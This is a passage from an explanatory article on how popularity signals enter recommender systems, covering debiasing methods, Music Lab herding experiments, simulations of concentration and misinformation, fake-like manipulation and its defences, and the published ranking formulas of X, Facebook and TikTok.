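The personal match isn't free of popularity either. A model learns it from past clicks, and popular items received more of those. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, gives the exact relationship for a common type of recommender, one trained to predict which item a user will choose next. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best score for item i in context c is

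score = log[p(i | c) / p(i)] + log p(i) + constant

Here p(i) is the item's share of all choices, and p(i | c) is its share among users in this context. The first term measures how much more often these users choose the item than people in general. The second is the item's popularity, which is the same for everyone. If an engineer trains such a model and then adds another log p(i) to the score, the score counts popularity twice.

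Adding log popularity to a model that already accounts for it can cause a large error. Suppose item A is 100 times as popular as item B overall, and one user chooses A at the average rate but B at 50 times the average rate. The user is then twice as likely to choose A as B, and the trained model already predicts these odds correctly. Adding log popularity again multiplies the odds by 100, which makes them 200 to 1.

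PP-Rec reduces the problem by fitting the match score and the popularity score together, since a match score that duplicated popularity would make its predictions worse. It also accounts for popularity when it infers a reader's interests. A click on a song by a particular singer can reveal more about someone's taste than a click on news of a president's impeachment, which almost everyone was reading about.

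Language models that generate recommendations can learn to favor popular items without anyone setting a weight for popularity. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei to write the title of the next article a reader would open. For 193,815 different starting articles, the most common next articles in the logs had 101,026 distinct titles. The model produced only 20,689 distinct titles, and a single garbled headline made up 13% of its output. It tended to reproduce titles more closely when they appeared more often in the logs.

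### Taking popularity out and putting it back

One remedy is to remove the effect of popularity during training and add an up-to-date estimate of it when ranking. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, argue that popularity affects logged clicks in two ways: people follow the crowd, and the previous recommender showed popular items more often. They want to keep the first effect and remove the second, which reflects the old system's choices more than users' interests.

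During training, their method treats the chance of a click as proportional to

match × (popularity at the time)^γ

Popularity here works like the virality share with a window of one period. The exponent γ sets how strongly popularity counts. If γ is 0.1 and one item is 100 times as popular as another, its popularity factor is 100^0.1, or about 1.6, times as large. For the model to predict that a user is equally likely to click on both, the less popular item's match must be about 1.6 times as high.

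To rank items for the next period, the method multiplies the match by a forecast of popularity:

score = match × (forecast popularity)^γ

forecast = latest share + a × (latest share − previous share)

With a = 0.5, an item whose share rose from 0.2% to 0.3% gets a forecast of 0.35%. Taking logarithms turns the score into a weighted sum, log match + γ × log popularity, so γ acts as a virality weight. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.25 and kept the one that best predicted held-out interactions.

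Tests of the method used logs from the video services Kwai and Tencent and the film-review site Douban. Each log was divided into ten periods, and the last was used for validation and testing. The table shows recall, the average percentage of a user's later choices that appeared among 20 recommendations.

| Method | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular in the latest period | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
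| Ordinary personal model | 0.5% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Personal model with popularity removed in training | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary personal model plus forecast popularity | 2.0% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Popularity removed in training, forecast added back | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |

Comparing the last two rows tests for double counting. Both add the same popularity forecast, but removing the old popularity first improves recall by 16% on Douban, 30% on Tencent and 43% on Kwai, where popularity changed fastest. Removing popularity helps even when nothing replaces it, probably because the ordinary model has learned which items used to be popular.

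Cheng describes a related method from 2021 that changes the training examples. The system learns to distinguish items that users chose from randomly drawn ones, and it draws items in proportion to their clicks. An item with 100 times as many clicks appears 100 times as often among the random examples, so popularity gives it no advantage. When ranking, the system adds the log of current popularity to the learned score once. In Cheng's own test on shopping logs from Alibaba, keeping popularity separate reduced its trace in the learned scores by 98.6%, but the model predicted held-out choices slightly less well.

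### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer news recommenders use article age more precisely. Ryu, Ko and Kim (2025), in *Is This News Still Interesting to You?*, found that sports stories on a Norwegian news site got 90% of their clicks within about ten hours, while consumer stories took more than two weeks. Readers also differed in how long they stayed interested in the same topic. Their system, LIME, estimates how long each reader stays interested in each topic and lowers an article's score as that time runs out. Added to the strongest of five existing recommenders, it raised AUC from 84.1 to 87.7 on the Norwegian data, but only from 68.2 to 68.8 on MIND-small, a public set of Microsoft News clicks.

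Language models have since improved on the MIND-small result. *DeciForm* (2026) adapts a nine-billion-parameter language model to predict clicks from a reader's history and each article's title, abstract and category. It reaches an AUC of 72.3 and an nDCG@10 of 46.9 without a separate popularity score.

PP-Rec's 71.1 and 50.5 come from different data, so the comparison is loose. But three older recommenders were tested both on MSN by Qi and colleagues and on MIND-small by Ryu and colleagues, and their AUCs differ by less than 0.6 points between the two tests. This suggests that a small 2021 model with live click rates was roughly as accurate as a much larger language model now is with text and history alone. It is not yet known whether live click rates would still add much to the larger model.

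Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, measured how much each kind of information contributes on MIND-small. They picked one article from each list and checked whether the reader had clicked it. Random picks would be right 21.8% of the time, and picks based on past click rate alone were right 26.1% of the time. A language model trained on clicks was right 28.9% of the time using the headlines, and 38.2% when it also had the reader's history. Personal history matters far more here than in the MSN test, where click rate almost matched the personal methods. Part of the difference between the two results may come from the data, since a public sample can't reproduce the last hour's click rates across a whole service.

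### What logged clicks leave out

All of these methods choose the weight that best predicts clicks or similar reactions, so the weight is good for readers only to the extent that what they click on is good for them. Jung and An mention clickbait that people dislike but still click on. If such a headline attracts everyone, its popularity predicts clicks well, and training raises g. Removing popularity bias doesn't solve this, because the corrected model still predicts clicks. Cheng notes that logged popularity reflects both people's preferences and what the platform showed them and where, and that the correction can't separate the two.

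The logs also depend on the recommender that produced them. Yoneda and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the articles each user had seen. With two of the three ways of grouping users, click counts now clearly beat click rate, which had been slightly or moderately better when all articles were candidates. They attribute this reversal to the app's existing system, which already sorted articles by click rate. Most articles users saw had high click rates, so click rate could no longer distinguish well between them.

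A learned g has the same weakness. PP-Rec compares clicked and unclicked articles from the same list, and if the old system filled its lists with popular stories, those pairs contain little information about how much popularity matters. Once the new g goes live, it changes the lists, the clicks and the popularity scores from which the next g is learned. An offline test keeps all of these fixed, so it can find the best weight for predicting last month's clicks, but that weight may not be the best once the service uses it.

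## How a shared popularity signal affects quality, concentration and manipulation

People may click on an item only because it is already popular, so a popularity score can predict clicks well and still promote mediocre items. To tell whether popularity reflects quality, researchers need to know how each item would have done if nobody had seen what others chose. Real platforms don't provide this comparison, since each item has only one history.

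### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website, Music Lab, and ran several copies of it in parallel. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for American teenagers. Participants chose a song, rated it while it played and could then download it.

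About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 participants, and all songs started with zero downloads.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The unsorted version showed the songs in random order, and the sorted version put the most downloaded songs at the top of a single column. The figures below come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads to nearly 1 if one song has them all.

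| | Unsorted | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Without download counts, the Gini coefficient in the sorted experiment was only 0.19. Sorting changes both what people know and where the songs appear, so some participants may have clicked on the top song because it was at the top. That matters less for recommenders, which also control position.

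The hits also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. In both experiments, this difference was larger than the one between random halves of the group that saw no counts. It was about 50% larger in the sorted experiment than in the unsorted one, though this comparison was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

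Quality still affected success to some extent. The researchers measured quality by each song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts, though Salganik and Watts point out that this really measures appeal to these participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success varied most for the most appealing songs, so flops were easier to predict than hits.

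Averaging over many worlds removes much of the luck. The songs' average ranks across the eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between the two experiments. A platform can't take such an average because it has only one world.

A later experiment had 2,930 participants, who were mostly older and less often American. Those who saw the counts listened to 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier sorted experiment. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the worlds differed less from each other. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed because people listened to more songs. The evidence for this is weak because there were only two worlds to compare.

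### False download counts

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tested the effect of false download counts with 12,207 participants. They let songs build up real downloads, then inverted the ranking in some worlds so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole didn't stay inverted. The false counts also weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A distorted popularity signal can therefore reduce a platform's engagement as well as its quality.

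The best songs could recover because participants were free to scroll past the top of the list and try others. On an endless-scroll feed, users can't look for a video that the recommender has stopped showing, so it can recover only if the recommender shows it again.

### Why early luck persists

A simple model shows how long a lucky start can last. Suppose that a fraction m of users copy earlier users, choosing each item in proportion to its downloads so far, and that the rest choose independently. Copying preserves the current shares on average, so only the independent choices correct them. After n downloads, the average gap between an item's actual share and the share it would get from independent choices is proportional to

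1 / n^(1 − m)

In this example, 60% of people who choose independently between two songs, A and B, prefer A, but B happens to get 12 of the first 20 downloads. The table shows how many downloads it takes, on average, for A to catch up with B.

| Fraction of users who copy | Total downloads when A draws level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 640 |
| 0.9 | about 20,000 |
| 1 | never |

Salganik and Watts call this kind of process cumulative advantage. A short memory window would make the system forget the first 20 downloads sooner. But if the recommender favours the leader more than in proportion to its share, an early lead can become locked in, and even a steady supply of independent choices may not reverse it.

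Popularity can still be useful when judging quality takes effort. In the model in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018), the effort of exploring determines how much users rely on popularity instead of quality. Popularity helps the best items reach the top only within a narrow middle range of effort. This is probably because users can find good items without help when exploring is easy, and when it is too hard, they all copy an early leader that few people have checked.

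### Mixing personal and popular choices

*Consumption and performance* (Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020) simulates how recommendations change as users keep following them. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. In each round, some users consume an item, decide how much they like it and may submit a rating. The system adds the ratings to its database and makes new recommendations. Because the simulation generates users' true preferences, researchers can measure how relevant an item really is to a user, which they can't do with click logs.

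The more users relied on recommendations, the less useful the recommendations tended to become. Predictions got less accurate, and users consumed a narrower range of items. Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues call this the performance paradox.

The exception was a hybrid strategy, in which users relied on both personalised and popularity-based recommendations. The items they consumed became substantially more relevant over time, and good items rose to the top. This didn't happen when users relied on popularity alone.

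The copying model suggests why. If everyone follows the popular list, m is 1 and nothing corrects early luck. Personalised choices bring in other items, and those that people like can then become popular and reach users whose histories would never have led to them. However, a system that relies only on personalised recommendations gets ratings mainly for items it already predicted the user would like, so it rarely finds other items the user would like. Recommending popular items too provides some ratings from outside that range.

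Users here combine the two kinds of recommendation through their own choices, not through a single score, so the result doesn't correspond to a value of ω. A weighted sum could show someone only popular items if ω is high enough, while a user who draws on both kinds of recommendation keeps getting some of each.

### Variety for one user and for everyone

Suppose 100 people each drink only their favourite tea, and each has a different favourite. A recommender then leads them all to drink the same five bestsellers. Each person now drinks five teas instead of one, but the group as a whole drinks only five instead of 100. Researchers call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the "diversity paradox".

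Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, looked for it in simulations based on the real histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The simulations covered two years of choices with eight personalised recommenders, each retrained regularly. For each choice, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves.

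On Amazon, following recommendations usually made total sales more concentrated. The effect was strongest with the recommender SpectralCF, where the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95 as the adoption rate went from 0 to 1. The overlap between different customers' purchases more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders. None of the eight recommenders simply ranks items by popularity, but all of them learn from past purchases, which favour popular items.

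Individual diversity changed only slightly on Amazon but rose sharply on Last.fm. Barlacchi and colleagues measure it by how evenly a person's consumption is spread over the items they have consumed, not by how many different items they try. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made listening more even mainly by redistributing it among artists people already listened to.

Individual diversity also fell steadily over time in the simulations, at every adoption rate, and the researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But diversity fell even at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows the recommendations, so something else must contribute. One possible cause is the rule for unaided choices, which takes 40% of a user's options from items popular with everyone and another 40% from the user's own most frequent choices.

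*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation with MovieLens data in which content-based filtering made consumption less concentrated, while collaborative filtering based on similar users made it more concentrated.

### Concentration without any difference in quality

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which no post is better than any other. Its 1,000 users write posts, comment and react for 30 days. When a user opens the feed, the recommender picks up to 12 posts from the last 36 hours, and the user reacts to or comments on one of them at random. Any large difference in attention must therefore come from luck and the ranking rule.

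The table shows how unequally posts appeared in feeds and what percentage appeared at least once.

| Ranking rule | Gini coefficient | Posts shown at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% |
| Most popular first | 0.99 | 1.8% |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% |
| Newest first, mainly from followed accounts | 0.57 | 93.1% |
| Most popular first, mainly from followed accounts | 0.84 | 74.3% |

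When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, the order was almost fixed within two hours. By then, the correlation between a post's popularity and how often it would appear later was 0.98. With collaborative filtering, this correlation stayed below 0.03. Under the popularity ranking, more than two thirds of the people who posted never had a post appear in anyone's feed.

Giving priority to followed accounts let many more posts circulate, because each user's feed drew on a different set of accounts, but it also helped people who already had many connections. Compared with showing the newest posts from followed accounts, ranking those posts by popularity increased the share of users the best-connected creators reached by up to about 40 percentage points. In larger simulated networks, giving priority to followed accounts no longer limited the concentration caused by popularity.

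The result for collaborative filtering is probably too favourable, because users react at random and so no post gathers a group of people who really like it. Several collaborative filtering recommenders in Barlacchi and colleagues' study started from real histories in which some items were already popular, and they concentrated Amazon sales further. The popularity result is also extreme, because users always pick from the 12 posts in the feed and all feeds rank the same pool. But it does show that a ranking can make some items far more popular than others of identical quality.

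### Misinformation and the recommender

*Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared recommenders in a simulated network of 200 users. About 7% were bots, which shared false news readily, and 3% were influencers with many followers. One tenth of the initial news items were false. A user counted as "infected" after engaging with a false item and could recover after 40 time steps.

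The table gives averages over the simulations. The last column compares the fraction of false items in the recommendations with their fraction in the whole pool, so a positive number means the recommender over-represented them.

| Recommender | Users infected | Excess of false items |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 26.3% | −0.012 |
| Collaborative, based on similar items | 26.7% | −0.018 |
| Collaborative, based on similar users | 39.8% | 0.007 |
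| Random | 40.5% | 0.002 |
| Popularity-based | 47.6% | 0.058 |

Popularity performs poorly largely because the model assumes that false items start with a higher engagement score (1.5) than true ones (1.0). Both scores decay by about 10% per time step, so a false item published four steps ago still scores about as high as a new true one. A recommender that ranks by engagement will therefore favour false news. If true news started with the higher score, the same recommender would tend to favour true news, although the bots would still push it towards false news.

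The assumption has some support, since research reported by Dolan found that misinformation provokes more outrage and that outrage increases sharing. The simulation shows how a popularity ranking can spread content that already has an advantage to many more users, but it doesn't test the assumption itself.

The differences among the other recommenders have a less direct explanation. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that matching similar users groups naive people together, so false items spread among them, while matching similar items may separate good content from bad. An earlier study they cite found that both kinds of collaborative filtering recommended more misinformation, so the low figure for matching similar items may depend on the details of this model.

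The content-based result is also hard to explain. Users of the content-based recommender received only about 8% fewer false items than users of the random recommender, yet about 35% fewer of them were infected at any time. The false items may have gone repeatedly to the same people, but the averages don't show whether they did.

### Why fake engagement pays

A shared signal is a natural target for bots and organised groups because one like raises an item's virality share for every user. Such manipulation is much older than social media. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, people hired to applaud or heckle in theatres, and shill bidders, who place fake bids to push up an auction price.

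The closed loop makes fake likes more powerful because real people add to them. The earlier lock-in calculation, with 11 equally likeable items and α = 7, can be extended to show this. Let f be the fraction of all likes that come from fake accounts, and suppose that they all go to one item. Its virality share p then settles where

p = f + (1 − f) · softmax(7ωp)

The first term is the fake likes, and the second is the likes from real users who were shown the item.

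| ω | Fake likes needed for a takeover, as a share of all likes |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | no lasting takeover |
| 0.7 | about 9% |
| 0.8 | about 5% |
| 0.9 | about 3% |
| 1.0 | about 2% |

At ω = 0.8, an item needs 40% of recent likes before it can keep rising without help. If the recommender counts only likes from the latest step, 44 fake accounts alongside 500 real users, supplying about 8% of likes, can push an item to that share in about ten steps. Real users then keep it at the top even if the fake accounts leave. At ω = 0.6, the item falls back once the fake likes stop.

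The calculation leaves out differences in taste, which would make some items much harder to promote and others easier. An attacker would do best with an item that many people already find acceptable.

Experiments with people, such as the one that inverted the Music Lab rankings, confirm that false signals of popularity can attract real ones. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* lists many other studies in which people followed an apparently bad choice made by others. In one of them, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single undeserved upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Readers tended to correct undeserved downvotes, so inflating an item's popularity may be easier than suppressing it.

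### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to ignore or discount likes from suspicious accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts like a post and 500 of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real users. If the platform ignores all flagged accounts, the fake share of likes falls from 5% to about 0.5%. But 190 of the 640 flagged accounts, or 30%, belong to real people. These mistakes do more harm if they fall mainly on one group, such as enthusiastic fans or campaigners who all like the same post within minutes.

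A platform can discount an account's likes without telling the account holder, which gives an attacker less information about what the detector catches. In Music Lab, Salganik and colleagues similarly let everyone take part but left questionable data out of the analysis, because blocking people would have encouraged them to give false information. But real users whose likes are discounted by mistake don't know to complain, so the platform may not notice its errors.

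A longer memory window protects against short bursts of fake likes. Suppose 500 real users spread their likes evenly over 11 items at each step, and 200 fake accounts like one of those items for a single step. The item's virality share jumps from 9% to 35% if the window is one step, but only to 16% with five steps and 10% with 50. A genuine burst of 200 extra likes would be diluted just as much, so the feed also reacts more slowly to real news. Fake likes also stay in the count for longer. A sustained campaign can still reach the same final share, though the attacker has to keep it up for longer.

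The platform could instead delay counting new likes to give itself time to check them. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, which posts would get nearly all the attention was settled within two hours, so a check that takes a day would come too late unless the likes were held until it finished. But posts in that simulation last only 36 hours, so even a 12-hour delay would take up a third of their lifetime. During the delay, the recommender would have to rely on personal fit or another signal, and urgent news would suffer most.

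The way a platform turns counts into exposure can also make manipulation easier. On a list of the ten most-read articles, a few fake reads can move an article from eleventh to tenth place, where it starts attracting real readers. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2014), cited in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), found that choosing articles at random, with better odds for the most-read ones, resists common kinds of manipulation better than a fixed list. A few extra reads then improve an article's chances only slightly. However, readers sometimes see a less popular article in place of one that more people wanted to read.

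## How large platforms use popularity in their feeds

Davidson and Ye add popularity to the score as an explicit term with its own weight, ω. Popularity can enter a real feed in three ways, only one of which has a weight like this.

Popularity can influence a feed in three ways. A platform can add an explicit popularity term, a count or share of everyone's reactions, to each item's score, as Netflix did. Popularity can also be an input to a model that predicts how one user will react. If people tend to like posts that already have many likes, the model learns this, and a high count raises its predictions by an amount that no engineer chose. Finally, popularity can affect which items reach the final ranking. A platform first narrows millions of items to a few thousand, and if it prefers popular items at that stage, they can fill the feed even when the final score ignores popularity.

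The main ranking formula that X has published, and those that journalists obtained from Facebook and TikTok, score an item by what the platform expects the individual viewer to do. They have no explicit popularity term, and therefore no ω, but popularity can still affect the ranking through the other two routes.

### The formula behind X's For You feed

X released part of its ranking code in March 2023, under its old name Twitter, and a new version in January 2026. In the notes to an update of 15 May, X (2026) gives the formula as a weighted sum:

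score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

A model called Phoenix predicts how likely a viewer is to take each of a set of actions on a post, which include liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. It bases these predictions mainly on what that viewer has liked, shared and replied to before.

On 13 August X also published the weights. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and Li and Gao (2026) give three of the 2023 weights in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. X keeps changing the numbers. The December column comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of the newest release. A dash marks a weight that these sources don't give.

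| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Sending the post in a direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | – | −234 | −234 |

The weights in X's August figures multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Many readers thought the figures meant that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Predicted reports therefore subtract less than half as much from the average post's score as predicted likes add, despite their much larger weight.

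### Why a weight on shares isn't a weight on virality

The weight of 20 for copying a link works differently from ω, although it looks like a reward for viral posts. Suppose a viewer who follows birdwatchers has two candidates, a football clip that half the country is sharing and a little-seen post about a rare owl. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are those from August.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link | Score | Score if the link weight is 40 |
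|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 2% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Owl post | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.120 | 0.140 |

Doubling the weight on link copying increases the owl's lead, because this viewer is more likely to share the owl. Raising ω would help the football clip for every viewer.

Popularity matters in X's formula only if it changes the predictions. If the model's inputs showed that thousands of people were sharing the football clip, the model might raise this viewer's predicted chance of sharing it from 0.05% to 0.2%, and the clip would gain 0.03 points at the August weight. But the popularity effect would then be part of the predicted probability, so the platform couldn't increase it by changing the link weight without also giving more importance to what the viewer personally likes to share.

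X's design also differs from a virality share in that Phoenix scores each post without considering the other candidates, whereas one item's virality share can rise only if others fall. X chose this so that a post's score stays the same whatever else is in the batch, which lets the system store and reuse scores. The code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that a viewer who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same stored pool.

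A like on X also has a narrower effect than one in Davidson and Ye's model. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, one person's reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. This is closer to collaborative filtering than to virality-based filtering.

### Popularity among X's inputs and candidates

It is harder to tell how much popularity influences Phoenix's predictions. The 2023 model used several thousand features of the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement, which could have included counts of likes. X now says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the model learns relevance from people's sequences of reactions. The same notes list a component that fetches engagement counts for candidate posts. This doesn't prove that the ranking model uses the counts, since filters and other parts of the system may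 need them.

Popularity could also affect which posts become candidates. Posts from accounts the viewer follows come from a store of recent posts. Phoenix finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by comparing a list of numbers for the viewer with one for each post, much as matrix factorisation does. Cheng showed that scores of this type can absorb popularity from past choices.

Early likes have a more direct role. In the August code, X could raise one post per feed to around 15th or 16th place in the viewer's ranking if the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. An optional version, switched off at the time, estimated each new post's like rate and tried out the most promising one. By early December, according to Mick, the rule covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers, and early likes decided which new post X tried on strangers.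 The trial lasts two hours or 200 views. Mick also reports that a post's first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to find it.

This is a popularity signal, but it affects only a small part of the feed, at a very early stage. Luck has a large influence at such low numbers. If 2% of viewers like one post and 3% like another, the posts will average four and six likes after 200 views. The weaker post will still get more likes than the other about a fifth of the time.

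The newest release also contains a rule, which is switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X labels this pattern "negativity" in its code. The rule is the clearest case in the code of a ranking adjustment that depends on how everyone else has responded to a post.

Other rules make it hard for anything to take over a feed completely. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and later ones never less than 25%. Posts by strangers keep 75%. The system then replaces some high-scoring posts that are too similar to others. It also removes posts the viewer has already seen, so a single post can't appear hundreds of times, as the viral item does in Davidson and Ye's simulations. A stance could still appear that often if enough different posts expressed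 it.

### How far the published code can be trusted

The published code can't be used to confirm what X actually runs. After the 2023 release, Messing's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* found no sign that the code was fake, but called it heavily redacted. Some of its scoring parameters belonged to a search engine that fetched candidate posts and had no part in the final ranking. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* later doubted that a partial release would clarify much, because the role of X's Grok model in the feed remained unclear.

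The August 2026 release settles some of this. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that it is 10 to 15 times larger than what X had published before, and that X's head of product told TechCrunch outsiders can run the ranker. But they have to run it on synthetic data or in a reduced form. A researcher would need the full trained model and real posts to measure how much popularity affects the predictions. They could then change a post's like count while keeping everything else the same.

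### Misinformation and amplification on X

Li and Gao built their own version of the 2023 ranking to test whether its formula favours misinformation. They used about 40 million posts on the 2024 US election and classified posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to, which was possible for only 2.2% of them.

Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites got fewer replies. Replies made up 33% of their combined replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46% for posts linking to reliable sites. In a weighted sum, a high chance of likes and reposts can make up for a low chance of replies. Li and Gao argue that this gives unreliable sources more exposure than they would get if the formula required replies or quotes, which take more thought.

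They therefore propose multiplying the score by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ)/c))

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate opens. In their simulations, θ = 1 reduced the unreliable posts' share of exposure by 5%, and θ = 2 reduced it by about 8%. Changing the weights worked much worse. Of the 2,083 combinations of weights they tried, 74% increased the advantage of unreliable posts over reliable ones. X's new weights from August 2026 had no statistically significant effect on that advantage and left the posts in almost the same order as before.

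The simulation doesn't personalize the feed as X does. Its ranker uses 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day, but none of the viewer, so each post gets the same score for everyone. The score therefore predicts general popularity, which is closer to ω = 1 than to the formula X published. The substitution effect is also small on average. With the predicted probabilities Li and Gao report, likes and reposts contribute only about a seventh of an unreliable post's score, because a reply had 27 times the weight of a like.

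On average, posts linking to unreliable sites got about a third as many impressions as posts linking to reliable sites. "Amplification" in this study means more exposure than under a different formula, so unreliable posts can be amplified and still get less exposure than reliable news.

The same data show that attention on X is highly concentrated. Among the 18,884 original posts with a credibility label, the top tenth received 98% of the impressions, and the Gini coefficient was 0.97. Morini and colleagues got 0.99 in their simulation when the feed showed the most popular posts first. This similarity does not establish that X ranks by popularity, because accounts on X differ enormously in their number of followers, and that alone can produce very unequal view counts.

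Earlier audits that Li and Gao review found that X's feed amplified right-leaning politics, emotional and toxic posts, and unreliable sources. These audits compare the feed with a baseline, such as posts in chronological order, so they measure the whole system and can't show whether predicted reactions, candidate selection or popularity caused the difference. In studies of a single account, news about the account's owner may also affect views. For example, one analysis found that views of Elon Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Slashdot commenters take this as proof that the algorithm changed, while others point out that the endorsement was major news and would have attracted views anyway.

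### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's January 2018 update, which Germano and colleagues studied with surveys, was meant to favour posts that led to conversations between people, especially friends and family. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published the MSI point system from leaked documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to how close the two people interacting were.

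As on X, the feed used predictions of these interactions for each viewer. But Facebook also predicted what would happen after the viewer passed a post on, which it called downstream MSI. In simplified form, the value of showing someone a post was

value = expected points from the viewer + chance of a reshare × expected points from people further along

Suppose a viewer would give a friend's holiday photo 2 points on average and an angry political post 1 point. The viewer has a 0.2% chance of resharing the photo, which would add 100 points, and a 1% chance of resharing the political post, which would add 200. The photo's expected total is 2.2 points (2 + 0.2% × 100) and the political post's is 3 (1 + 1% × 200), so Facebook would show the political post first, even though this viewer prefers the photo.

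Of the designs described here, the downstream term comes closest to rewarding virality within a personal score, because it scores a post on other people's reactions. It differs from ω in that it uses a forecast of those reactions rather than past likes, and the forecast counts only if this viewer is likely to pass the post on.

Facebook later reversed parts of the change. The Journal reported that the company removed the downstream boost for posts about civic and health matters, but that Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if that meant a significant loss of MSI. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a later Washington Post analysis of the emoji weights, based on leaked documents and interviews with employees. The Post found that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It cut the angry face to four in 2018 and all emoji to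 one and a half in early 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

These reversals make the 2018 change hard to study as one event. Facebook's feed has also changed since then. Meta now describes it as a mix of posts from a user's connections and posts from people the user may not know yet, so a post can reach strangers without anyone resharing it.

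### TikTok and follower counts

TikTok hasn't published its ranking code. In a 2020 post on its website, it named three groups of signals: what users do (such as liking, sharing and finishing videos), information about the video (such as captions, sounds and hashtags), and device and account settings, which count for less. It said that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier successful videos were "direct factors" in recommendations, but acknowledged that accounts with more followers tend to get more views.

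The statement covers only the direct use of follower counts. Followers can still supply the early views and likes that help a video reach other people, even if the ranking model is never given the follower count. The statement also concerns the account's popularity, not the video's. TikTok's help pages list a video's number of views among the information it uses, so popularity seems to be an input to the predictions, though its influence is unknown.

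In 2021 The New York Times described an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified formula for scoring videos. The formula multiplies the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, along with the expected playing time, by a separate value for each, then adds the results. It has the same structure as X's formula and no separate term for virality. Davidson and Ye's model therefore matches TikTok's endless feed better than it matches TikTok's scoring.

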